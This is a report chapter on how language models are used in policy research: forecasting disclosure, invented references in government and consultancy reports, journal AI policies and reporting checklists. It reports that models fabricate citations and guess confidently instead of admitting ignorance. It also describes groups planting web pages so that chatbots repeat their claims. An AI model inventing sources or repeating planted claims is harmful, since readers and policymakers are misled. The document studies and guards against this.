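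The standard rules of the forecasting platform Metaculus exclude bots from prizes unless a competition allows them. People may use AI tools if their forecasts "reflect their own decisions and understanding", and the rules don't require them to disclose this. A forecast under a person's name, or a crowd average, may therefore rely heavily on a model.

Metaculus and RAND ran a forecasting tournament on policy questions in late 2025. Its rules prohibited bots and automation, but the standard rules otherwise applied (Metaculus, 2025). Entrants could apparently still ask a chatbot for advice.

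Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, a tournament for forecasting bots, bars human involvement in the forecasts and requires each bot to post a comment explaining its reasoning. Developers must be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and must let Metaculus inspect the code. To receive a prize in the summer tournament, they also had to complete a survey about their methods (Metaculus, 2026). These rules don't make every method public. The developer of the winning bot in spring 2026 published an overview but not the code, and Metaculus shared the overview but didn't present it as an explanation of the bot's success.

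ForecastBench accepts anonymous submissions, and Dominus notes that outside teams don't publish what information their prompts contained. A policy researcher could therefore cite a system with an excellent score without being able to tell readers how it works.

Some forecasters disclose their commercial interests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI forecasters are now close to top human performance, though he argued the opposite a year earlier. He also mentions that he has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. Readers need this disclosure from anyone who recommends a forecasting system, including the firm that sells it.

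Policy organisations have used forecasts from crowds for years. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected predictions from several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public, and used the combined estimates to inform RAND's research. The initiative has closed, leaving a read-only archive. A crowd's estimate and a model's estimate can look identical in a report, so the author has to label which one it is. A tournament's disclosure rules no longer apply once an author quotes a forecast elsewhere.

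### Why a public record matters

Researchers usually cannot repeat a search-based forecast exactly. The model's output involves random sampling, the model may be withdrawn, and the search results change. By 2028, a search about the council's road injuries will return the actual number. The analyst can save every page the model opened so that someone else can repeat the later steps, but a newer model's training data may already include the number of people injured.

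A time-stamped public record partly makes up for this. If the analyst posts her forecast on a public platform in December 2026, anyone can confirm that she made it before the outcome and score it afterwards, even without access to the model. Dominus recalculated ForecastBench's market scores from 423,396 archived forecasts without rerunning the systems that made them.

The record of an analyst's forecasts can't show how she arrived at a number or whether she discarded other runs. It has to include her failures. If 20 people each guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of them will get all five right. A company that publishes only its successful forecasts could look skilled for the same reason. Metaculus limits each developer to one prize-eligible bot and ranks bots by total score, so a developer is less likely to win through a few lucky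 answers.

### What to report with a forecast

The table shows what the council could publish with its forecast. The details are invented.

| Item | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will police record fewer than 40 injuries on the council's residential streets from 1 January to 31 December 2027? |
| Resolution rule | Police figures for all injuries, slight or serious, as published on 31 March 2028, ignoring later revisions |
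| Date of forecast | 7 December 2026, with a link to the public record |
| Model | Exact dated version, with the scaffold's version and full prompt |
| Training cut-off | June 2026, as stated by the developer |
| Sources retrieved | List of 23 pages with saved copies; none contained a market price or another forecast |
| Number of samples | Five: 60, 66, 70, 72 and 92 per cent |
| Aggregation rule | Median, chosen before the runs |
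| Human adjustment | Lowered from 70 to 65 per cent because a school will open on one of the streets |
| Track record | Average Brier score of 0.19 on 60 earlier forecasts of local road injuries, compared with 0.21 for a forecast based on past injury rates |

Reporting the adjustment separately lets readers see whether it helped. If police record 36 injuries, the model's 70 per cent will score 0.09 and the analyst's 65 per cent will score about 0.12, which means her adjustment made the forecast worse. One comparison is weak evidence, but 60 would show whether her adjustments usually improve the forecast.

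The track record is the hardest entry to provide. It should cover forecasts that the same pipeline made on similar questions before the answers were known. It also needs a simple comparison, such as past injury rates or a market price, because a Brier score of 0.19 could be good on difficult questions and poor on easy ones. A tournament result is a reasonable substitute only if the tournament used similar questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the resolved questions skewed towards the shortest time horizons, so results on them are weaker evidence of how accurate a forecast for 2035 will be.

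Some subjects also seem unusually difficult to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single underestimate.

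The council probably cares most about what the speed limit would do. To estimate this, the analyst could ask for the chance of fewer than 40 injuries if the limit goes ahead, and again if it doesn't. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought models had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters.

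Even two accurate conditional forecasts might not isolate the limit's effect. Suppose the council is more likely to adopt the limit if injuries rise sharply this winter. The model may then forecast more injuries for the year with the limit because the limit would be a response to dangerous roads. Adding the winter's figures and other causes to the question could help, and at least one company tries something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. The council will also observe only one of the two futures, so it can never score both forecasts. If it reports the difference between the two probabilities as the limit's effect, it should label that number an untested estimate, even if the model has a good record on ordinary questions.

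## Invented references in policy documents

An invented reference can enter a report without the author noticing, whereas an analyst who publishes a model's labels or forecasts usually knows that a model produced them. An invented reference can get in when someone asks a chat assistant to tidy a paragraph or suggest studies, and the published report then includes a footnote to an article that nobody wrote. The footnote looks like the others, so readers will assume the research exists.

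### How a model produces a reference that doesn't exist

A language model produces a reference the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Suppose the council's analyst asks for a study of 20 mph limits and injuries. The model generates a surname common in writing about road safety, then a title, journal and year that fit what came before. A famous paper's details appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually correct. On an obscure topic, the model may combine one article's author with another's journal. The chance of an error also rises with each added detail. If the author, title, journal, year and volume each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all five would be right only 59 per cent of the time.

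Training can make the problem of invented references worse. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers often train models with methods that penalise "I don't know" and reward confident, well-formed replies. It cites a 2023 study in which 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

Those models are long out of date. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models and found that improvement over time depended on the company. When the researchers didn't ask for references, none of 3,030 replies contained a formal one. Asking a model to "add citations to this paragraph" is therefore riskier than it sounds, because the model has to supply sources for claims already written.

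Current models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, as a share of the questions they fail to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm put this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

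These rates cover only the questions that a model doesn't get right, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest will give about 5.9 wrong answers, while one that answers 50 correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest will give 5.5. The test also covers facts in general, so its results can't be used to predict how many footnotes a model will invent.

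### A US funding policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the rules of a $101 million programme that funds local efforts to reduce teenage pregnancy. The new funding notices required grantees to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles. Two local governments and two non-profit organisations sued.

Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles. *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) reports that five could not be found as cited. Of those five, two appeared to be made up and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles didn't support the department's claims either. One was about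 sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex.

Judge Christopher Cooper inferred the use of AI from the references, not from any disclosure by the department. He called their faults "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Crosscheck writes that Cooper "found" that the policy rested on citations that do not exist, but this overstates the opinion, which describes only how the references appear at an early stage of the case.

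On 19 August, Cooper blocked the policy while the case continues, but the footnotes were a small part of his reasoning. He also concluded that the new requirements were probably too vague and that the department had not acknowledged how far it had departed from its earlier policy. In mid-September the two sides were still arguing over whether to hold the programme's funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

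The false references appeared where the department most needed evidence. Congress reserved three-quarters of the grant money for programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", but the department acknowledged in its notice a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. If someone did ask a model for supporting studies, few real ones were available for it to cite.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

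South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. News24 checked the bibliography and found that at least six of its 67 academic citations did not exist, according to The Next Web. Editors at three of the journals confirmed that they had never published the articles. The Next Web writes that the journals were real, but The African Mirror's *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research, created by AI* reports that some of them did not exist either.

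The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft 16 days after publication. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. His explanation was an inference, although he headed the department that wrote the document. In September, Whitehead (2026) quoted him in the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

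The government withdrew the whole policy instead of correcting the six references. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the public will not see a new draft before March 2027. Correcting the references would have been much faster, but it would not have shown whether the drafters had read the other 61 sources.

### Two consultancy reports

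Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers, and published the report in July 2025. In October, the Associated Press reported that Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had noticed that it cited a book under the name of a colleague who had never written it. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte eventually confirmed that it had used a language model.

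Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. If so, either they never depended on the false sources or they now have less support than the original report claimed. Even if the first version had named the model, readers would have had to look up each reference to learn which were false.

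In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported that a publication about AI by KPMG, another large consultancy, was full of AI hallucinations, meaning fluent model output that is false. The article also included a warning from GPTZero that false citations are increasing. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. This case is weaker evidence than the other three because it rests on a press report rather than a ruling, a minister's statement or a corrected edition.

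### Telling an invention from a typing error

A reference that nobody can find may be real but contain a mistake. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, cites a review that found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical papers.

If a typing error in a footnote gives the volume as 34 instead of 43, a search for the title will still find the article, and changing one number will fix the footnote. An invented reference can't be fixed this way, because the source doesn't exist. The three misattributed references in the American notices are harder to classify, because a search finds an article with a similar title. But correcting the journal's name would not have been enough if, as Crosscheck reports, the articles didn't support the claims.

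A footnote's appearance is a poor guide to whether its source exists. Invented references are usually well formatted, with believable dates and the names of real experts, though they tend to list fewer authors than real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* used such features to train a classifier, then tested it on references from models not used in training. Given one invented and one real reference, the classifier would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 83 per cent of the time. This is accurate enough to decide which footnotes to check first, but not to accuse an author of citing an invented source.

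Asking several models is more informative. The share of accurate references rose from 16.5 per cent to 95.6 per cent when at least three models gave the same reference. This check may become less reliable if so many papers copy an invented reference that several models learn it.

### How common invented references are

The best counts of invented references come from academic papers. Topaz and colleagues screened 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. The rate rose from about four invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. When the team checked, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers.

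In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described false alarms as the hardest technical problem. The team had more than 97 million references to verify. Wrongly flagging one in 10,000 would have produced 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of invented references that the published rates imply. The team therefore used several stages of checks, including a first screening by a language model, and had independent people review the results. The final system was 91 per cent accurate.

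The steep rise began in mid-2024, which fits the usual delay between submitting a paper written with AI and seeing it published. But the letter did not establish that AI was responsible, and Topaz thinks companies selling ready-made papers also contributed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method to check 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, removed items that were probably not academic, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate before language models became common as a baseline and attributed any later rise to invented references.

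Suppose that 600 of every 100,000 references could not be matched before 2023 and 900 cannot be matched now. The method would give an estimate of 300 invented references. It would not identify which 300, so each of the 900 unmatched references would have a one in three chance of being invented.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. By August, invented references made up 0.27 per cent of all references in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a server for working papers in social science and law. SSRN is the closest of the four to policy research. Most of the growth came from papers in which only a small share of references could not be matched, so an otherwise careful paper may contain one or two invented references.

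The two studies give very different rates for PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues' sample has about 51 references per paper, so a rate of 0.27 per cent means nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 24 times the highest rate in the *Lancet* letter. Topaz's team counted only references that its checks individually identified as invented, so it will have missed some. Zhao's team counted the whole rise in unmatched references, which could include real articles that have become harder to match for other reasons. On the other hand, Zhao's team accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, even if the work could not be found, and it did not count real titles with the wrong details. Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024, so the trend is better established than the rate.

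Neither study covers government or think tank reports. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse there, because these reports have no equivalent of academic indexes and journal review. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it on a similar scale.

### From a draft to a search result

Topaz began the research after nearly publishing an invented reference. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing the risk, had checked all the citations. His checks missed a false one that the tool had added, and the journal's editor queried it. Authors who check the bibliography and then ask a model to improve the prose can make the same mistake, so they need to check it again after the final edit.

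Moderators and journal reviewers miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent get past the moderators of a large preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there after journal review.

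Once a paper is published, other authors may copy its references without opening the sources. Google Scholar lists some works found only in other papers' bibliographies, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not trace to any real publication. An analyst who looks up a suspicious title may find one of these entries and conclude that the article exists. The analyst therefore has to open the article itself to confirm that it exists.

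Review articles are a particular concern because clinical guidelines and policy reports often rely on them. Topaz's team found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 in other papers. An analyst who cites a review may rely on a false source without having used a model.

### Pages written for AI systems to find

A real source can also be a poor basis for a claim if someone published it to influence what AI systems produce. Suppose a group that opposes the council's speed limit sets up a website with the name of a research institute and posts a dozen reports claiming that 20 mph zones increase injuries. Even if few people visit the site, a chat assistant that searches the web may summarise the reports, and the analyst may then read that "research by an independent institute" found an increase in injuries. The footnote will lead to a real page that contains the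 claim.

Researchers have studied this most closely with a group of pro-Russian sites called the Pravda network. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. In a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, only 5 per cent of replies repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly where reliable sources had published little on the question.

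The chatbots in both studies are now old, and the results depend heavily on the questions the researchers chose. But the second study's explanation should worry policy analysts, who often work on narrow local questions with little published research. A dozen planted reports would make little difference to a search about whether smoking causes cancer, but they could make up most of what a model finds about speed limits in one town.

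### Why the prompt doesn't help

Readers learn much less from a published prompt when the model was used for a literature search than when it was used for labelling. "Find five peer-reviewed studies on 20 mph limits" is a sensible request whether or not the studies exist. Running it again may produce five different references, which would not show whether the first five are real. The model could also return the same invented study every time, so a reproducible result may still be false.

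Looking up a cited source shows whether it exists, whichever model the author used and even if the author never disclosed using one. A lawyer, a newsroom and an academic found the American, South African and Australian errors this way, without seeing any prompts. Many think tanks already require authors to verify AI output, but someone could satisfy a rule that asks only for "human review" by reading the bibliography and finding it convincing.

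A useful check has several steps:

- Open the document on the publisher's site or in a library, and compare its authors, title and date with the footnote.
- Find the passage that supports the claim, and record the page number.
- For an unfamiliar organisation, find out who runs and funds it, and whether anyone outside it has cited its work.
- Repeat the first two steps for any reference that changed after the last check.

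Zhao and colleagues think citations of real sources that don't support the claim are more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Software can check whether a title exists, and Topaz wants journals to do this before they send a paper to reviewers. A person still has to read the cited passage to see whether it supports the claim.

Confirming that all 67 of the South African citations existed would have taken less than six hours at five minutes each. Even a spot check could have exposed the problem. If six of the 67 were false, a random sample of ten would have included at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time. In the American case, only two of the seven articles could be found as cited, so checking any three would have revealed at least one that could not. Finding one invented reference in a sample is a reason to check all the other references, since correcting only that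 one would leave any other invented ones in place.

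## What journals and reporting checklists require

A figure based on a model's labels is harder to check than a footnote, because readers need the model version, the prompt and the output, and usually only the author can supply them. Academic journals can refuse to publish a paper that doesn't provide them. Leading journals in political science and economics have two sets of rules that may apply, AI policies on what authors tell editors and readers and data policies on what authors deposit in a public archive.

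### Three policies in fourteen months

The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) introduced an AI policy in June 2025 and has rewritten it twice. In *AJPS AI Policy*, editors-in-chief Reiter and Berinsky first required authors to disclose any AI tool used on the manuscript or the underlying research, whether for copyediting or for mathematical proofs. They did not specify what a disclosure had to contain, so an author could apparently have complied by writing only that "ChatGPT" had labelled ten thousand speeches. AJPS relied on disclosure instead of policing because editors at other journals had stressed transparency and there was concern that no reliable tool could detect AI use.

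The April 2026 version, Reiter and Berinsky's *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, was much more specific. It asked for each tool's name, provider and version (for example, "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17, OpenAI"), so "ChatGPT" alone was no longer enough. Authors who didn't know the exact version had to say so and give approximate dates of use. All authors also had to describe the task and say who had reviewed the output, such as a research assistant or a subject expert.

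AJPS's current policy, the *AI Accountability and Transparency Policy for Authors*, dates from 11 August 2026. It exempts basic spelling and grammar correction, but no use that involves data or analysis, "however minor". It drops the earlier advice against using AI to draft large parts of a paper, but authors may not let AI replace their own judgement. Editors can now reject a paper if its author failed to disclose AI use.

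The August policy relaxes the rule on versions. Authors have to give the version and approximate dates only "when available", and the one remaining example, "Claude Opus 4", doesn't include a release date. Authors no longer have to say who checked the output or disclose that they didn't record the version. In announcing the changes, AJPS said that political scientists are sharply divided over AI and that the policy must conform to the rules of its publisher, Wiley, but it gave no specific reason for relaxing the rule on versions.

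The April wording was better for research that uses model output as evidence. A script that uses a dated release has to contain that release's name, so reporting it takes no extra work. But none of the three policies called for the prompt, the settings, the number of runs or an error rate.

The *American Political Science Review* (APSR) requires authors who use AI to analyse data to describe the process fully, including the tool's version, where others can get it, any modifications and the dates of use (APSR, *Preparing your materials*). A full description should also include the prompt, though the instructions don't mention prompts. Under guidelines adopted for its journals in April 2026, the International Political Science Association (IPSA) allows AI for data analysis and asks authors to describe such use in a separate statement (IPSA 2026).

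Economics has a lighter rule. The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* requires authors to describe AI use "briefly" when they submit a paper, so that the editors can learn how people use the tools, but authors don't have to tell readers. The rule covers AI used "in the preparation of the manuscript", and an economist could reasonably conclude that it excludes labelling data.

### What authors put in the archive

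Data rules can fill some of these gaps. AJPS's *Guidelines for Preparing Verification Files* (2023) require authors to deposit files for every accepted paper in a public archive before production begins. APSR's *Reproducibility guidelines* call for data in as raw a form as possible, along with the code that produces every table and figure. Staff check the package before publication.

APSR's guidelines don't mention language models, but several of the rules would apply to their use. Authors who collect original data must include any code that retrieves it from an online service, which could cover a labelling script. If the whole process is slow or needs unusual software, they must also deposit an "analysis dataset" that lets others produce the tables without repeating the earlier steps. For a study based on model labels, that would be a file of the labels. Authors who can't share their texts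 must explain how others can obtain them. If obtaining them isn't easy, the authors must supply artificial data that resembles the originals.

The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, revised in February 2026, doesn't mention language models either. It requires every program that turns raw data into analysis data, which would include a labelling script and any prompts in it. Authors may omit analysis data that they cannot publish, for instance because they are confidential, or that others can fully reproduce within a reasonable time. Nobody can guarantee that a closed model will produce the same labels again, so authors should have to deposit the labels unless they cannot publish them. But the policy doesn't explicitly require the model's raw replies, which a reader would need to check whether the script had turned "does not support" into "support".

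The AEA runs authors' code before accepting a paper, within reasonable limits of time and computing power. Its data editor, Lars Vilhuber, describes in *Reproducibility in an AI World* (2024) how difficult this can be with a language model. He tried to rerun a 2023 package in which GPT-4 listed 20 ways that AI might harm society. The script first stopped because it needed an access key, then failed because OpenAI had changed the software library it used. After he installed the older library, he got an error message that the dated model didn't exist or that he had no access to it. His account turned out to have no credit. When the script finally ran, the model returned a different list.

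Most of these problems had nothing to do with AI, and they are common in economics. Vilhuber reports that only 31 per cent of 8,280 replication packages from about 20 leading journals included a script that ran all the others in order. Almost none of the more than 1,700 packages he had handled himself used a language model. His paper *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* recommends depositing the prompts and the model's intermediate replies with the code, and suggests making a digital fingerprint of the log so that others can tell if someone edits it later. The AEA's policy doesn't include either suggestion.

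The staff of *Political Analysis* try to reproduce each paper's results and publish a note about the outcome, as described in the journal's *Making data available for replication*. They have a standard phrase for cases where they reran only "portions of the analysis due to reliance on third-party APIs". If a paper with that note used a language model to label its data, staff may have checked the regressions without repeating the labelling.

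### How 80 researchers chose 14 items

In June 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues. The paper presents its checklist, GUIDE-LLM, as a minimum standard for behavioural and social science studies in which a language model is integral to the research. The checklist isn't meant for papers in which a model only edited the text.

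The checklist's developers used a two-round Delphi method. Ten researchers drafted 29 possible items. In the first round, 68 experts scored each one from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The developers then dropped an item on environmental impact, which had a negative average, and merged six others into related items. In the second round, 80 experts, including the original 68, voted on the remaining 22. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes, and 14 passed.

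All 80 voters supported requiring the exact model name, and 79 supported requiring the exact prompts. Conversation transcripts received 53 votes, one short of the 54 needed. An item on leakage received 45 votes, and a comparison with other models or methods received 39. The eight rejected items are now optional.

Several experts told the organisers that they had rejected items they considered valuable because those items didn't apply to every study. That reason is reasonable for leakage, which matters less when a model labels new documents than when it predicts past events. The same reason is less convincing for comparisons between models, since changing the model altered the findings on job adverts and county employment.

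The agreement also has limits. The organisers offered panel members co-authorship, and 68 of the 80 were in North America or Europe. The organisers received few suggestions for new items and adopted none, so the final list depends heavily on what the ten original researchers thought to include.

The table matches each item to a failure that it can help readers detect. The first column follows the template for GUIDE-LLM.

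| What the author reports | Votes to include | Failure it can help detect |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 What the model did | 97.5% | Readers mistake a model's ratings for human judgements |
| A.2 How much people oversaw it | 73.8% | Output reaches the report without review |
| B.1 Exact model, provider, size, version and date | 100% | The company replaces the model but keeps its name |
| B.2 How the author reached the model, and whether requests were separate | 85.0% | Earlier items in a chat affect later labels |
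| B.3 Settings and number of runs | 93.8% | The author reports one unusual run |
| B.4 Extra training, web search, tools or agents | 83.8% | Search results reveal the answer to a forecast |
| B.5 Memory between conversations | 78.8% | Two analysts type the same prompt but the model receives different text |
| C.1 Exact prompts | 98.8% | A category has a vague or slanted definition |
| C.2 Standing instructions | 87.5% | Default instructions change the ratings |
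| D.1 Handling of personal data | 75.0% | Confidential replies go to a company without consent |
| E.1 Human validation | 85.0% | The model applies the wrong criteria |
| E.2 Processing of the model's replies | 77.5% | The script drops refusals or misreads labels |
| F.1 Code for the model calls | 85.0% | The published method differs from the one used |
| G.1 Funding and other ties | 72.5% | The author has an interest in the model doing well |

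Researchers can complete the GUIDE-LLM checklist accurately and still have a poor study. For example, they can tick "No" under E.1. Feuerriegel and colleagues chose not to set a minimum accuracy or a method of checking because human labels are expensive and can themselves be biased. To the criticism that checklists encourage people to tick boxes without thinking, they reply that researchers often omit even the exact model version or the prompt, and that a short list can prevent this. The instructions recommend completing the checklist during the research, since people may not remember such details later.

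### Where the checklist needs additions

GUIDE-LLM works fairly well for models that don't have a temperature setting. Authors report settings "as applicable" under item B.3, and the item's explanation covers reasoning effort and compression of the model's parameters. If the temperature can't be changed, the author should write "not adjustable", because a blank could also mean that the author used the default or forgot to record the setting.

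The checklist works less well for agents. Feuerriegel and colleagues developed it mainly for models that handle only text, and they accept that it may be impossible to report every prompt when using an agent. They suggest providing source code, configuration files or a description of how the agent works instead. Item B.4 has a box for web search, but readers can't learn from a ticked box which pages the agent opened. A transcript could show them, but transcripts are optional. AJPS doesn't expect authors to list the sources behind a tool's output. Anyone who cites an agent's findings should always provide a transcript and save each page the agent opened, along with the time it was opened.

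The requirements omit some useful information even for simple labelling. Authors have to report the number of runs but not how much the results varied between them. They can satisfy F.1 by sharing their code without the model's raw replies, which leaves readers with little to check once the company withdraws the model. Reporting errors for each group is optional, under an item on bias, although a difference in error rates between groups can create a false finding.

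Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's guidelines fill some of these gaps by setting disclosure standards for code, prompts, codebooks, training data and trained models. Readers can use the codebook to check whether people and the model followed the same definitions. The training data and trained model matter when researchers train their own model, such as the version of RoBERTa that labelled uncivil tweets.

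*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (Overton, Robison and Sheneman, 2025) is a guide for public administration researchers. TaMPER stands for Task, Model, Prompt, Evaluation and Reporting, and researchers document their decisions at each stage. They also state whether the model replaces a research participant, a coder or someone who extracts information. Stating this would help readers of policy reports, because a table of simulated answers can look exactly like a table of survey results. If the model simulates participants, researchers have to justify its realism and how well it represents the population. If it codes documents, they have to report measures such as precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels found). Overton and colleagues also suggest starting with at least four models from different families.

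Baltes and colleagues published eight guidelines for software engineering studies in 2025, and these suit agents better. Researchers who follow them describe the whole tool built around the model, publish logs of its interactions and include an open model as a baseline. The other five guidelines cover the model's role, its version and settings, human validation, suitable benchmarks and limitations.

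Reviews of existing research need different disclosures, because a prompt doesn't show which studies a model missed. The main guidance is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, and three similar organisations supported it in a joint statement in 2025. They asked reviewers to report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement. For example, a reviewer would have to disclose that a model had decided which studies to exclude.

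### A full record for 5,000 replies

Suppose a think tank uses a model to label 5,000 replies to a national consultation on a 20 mph limit, 4,000 from residents and 1,000 from businesses. It could publish the following record in an annex. The models and results are invented.

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Task | Label each reply "support", "oppose", "conditional" or "unclear" |
| Model | larch-3-2026-08-14, a closed model, through its owner's API; every response included this version name |
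| Dates | 5 to 7 October 2026 |
| Prompts | Full text in the archive, with the codebook for human labellers |
| Variants tried | Six drafts, tested on 200 replies from an earlier consultation; final wording chosen on 2 October. Two alternative wordings, each run once on all 5,000 replies, gave 56 and 60 per cent support |
| Settings | Low reasoning effort; temperature not adjustable; no tools, web search or memory; one reply per request |
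| Runs | Five, with support between 57.6 and 58.3 per cent; a reply counted as support if at least three runs gave that label |
| Processing | Fixed answer format; 31 of 25,000 requests failed, and all succeeded on a second attempt |
| Saved outputs | All 25,000 raw responses with their times, plus a fingerprint of the file |
| Public data | One row per reply, with its group, model labels, any human label and chance of selection; no text, because some replies identify people |
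| Personal data | Staff removed names and addresses first; the contract bars the model's owner from keeping the replies |
| Human check | Two trained staff members separately labelled a random 300 resident and 200 business replies without seeing the model's labels (kappa 0.82); a third settled disagreements |
| Errors, residents | Model counted 15 of 123 non-supporters as supporters and missed 9 of 177 supporters |
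| Errors, businesses | Model counted 18 of 128 non-supporters as supporters and missed 4 of 72 supporters |
| Result | 58 per cent support before correction and 55 per cent after (95 per cent interval 52 to 58); human labels alone give 54 per cent (50 to 59) |
| Second model | fenwick-30b, an open-weight model, with the same prompt: 53 per cent before correction and 56 per cent after |
| Limits | People chose whether to reply; counting conditional support as support would raise the estimate to about 61 per cent |
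| Funding | No money or free access from AI companies |

The model overcounted supporters in both groups. Among residents, it wrongly added 15 and missed 9, a net excess of 6 in 300, or 2 percentage points. Among businesses, the net excess was 14 in 200, or 7 points. Residents sent 80 per cent of the replies, so the correction lowers overall support by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 points.

The correction matters more for the comparison between groups. Based on the model's labels, support is 62 per cent among residents and 42 per cent among businesses. After correction, the figures are 60 and 35 per cent, so the gap grows from 20 to 25 points. Readers couldn't work this out if the annex gave only an overall error rate.

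The entry on limits shows that the largest uncertainty comes from how support is defined. Counting conditional support would add about six points, more than the effect of changing the model, the wording or the run. The interval from 52 to 58 doesn't include this uncertainty because it reflects only the random choice of replies for the human check.

Under the current AJPS policy, the authors would have to disclose the task, the model's name, the human oversight and, when available, the version and dates. GUIDE-LLM's core items would add the prompts, settings, number of runs, processing, treatment of personal data, human check and funding. Neither would require the results from other prompt wordings, the range between runs, the errors in each group or the second model's estimate. Readers need these to judge how easily the headline result could change.

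The human check takes the most work. At the Department for Transport's rate of 1 to 5 hours per 100 replies, each of the two labellers would need 5 to 25 hours. The script can record most of the rest.

Most readers will never open the annex, so the main text needs a short version beside the figure:

> A language model (Larch 3, released 14 August 2026) labelled all 5,000 replies, and staff independently labelled a random 500 to measure and correct the model's errors. After correction, 55 per cent of replies supported the proposal (95 per cent interval 52 to 58). The estimate was 58 per cent before correction, and a second model with the same correction gave 56 per cent. Counting conditional support would raise the main estimate to about 61 per cent. These figures describe only people who chose to reply.

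The executive summary should include at least the first two sentences so that it mentions the model's role, which the Tony Blair Institute's summary left out.

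## Whether authors comply, and what disclosure cannot show

Few published papers come with a record as full as the one for the 5,000 replies. Most of the research on what authors report comes from computer science, where many papers use language models. Nobody appears to have counted how often think tanks follow their own AI rules.

### What papers report and what reviewers expect

In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) examined 286 papers presented at three leading software engineering conferences since 2022. They also surveyed members of the programme committees that choose the papers. Of the 612 people they invited, 105 responded, and the analysis covers the 89 who completed the survey and had reviewed papers about language models.

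| What authors report | Papers that did so | Reviewers who called it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | 92% | 98% |
| Exact version | 16% | 82% |
| Prompt, word for word | 58% | 69% |
| Reasons for the prompt's design | 51% | 55% |
| Prompt as a possible source of error | 22% | 61% |

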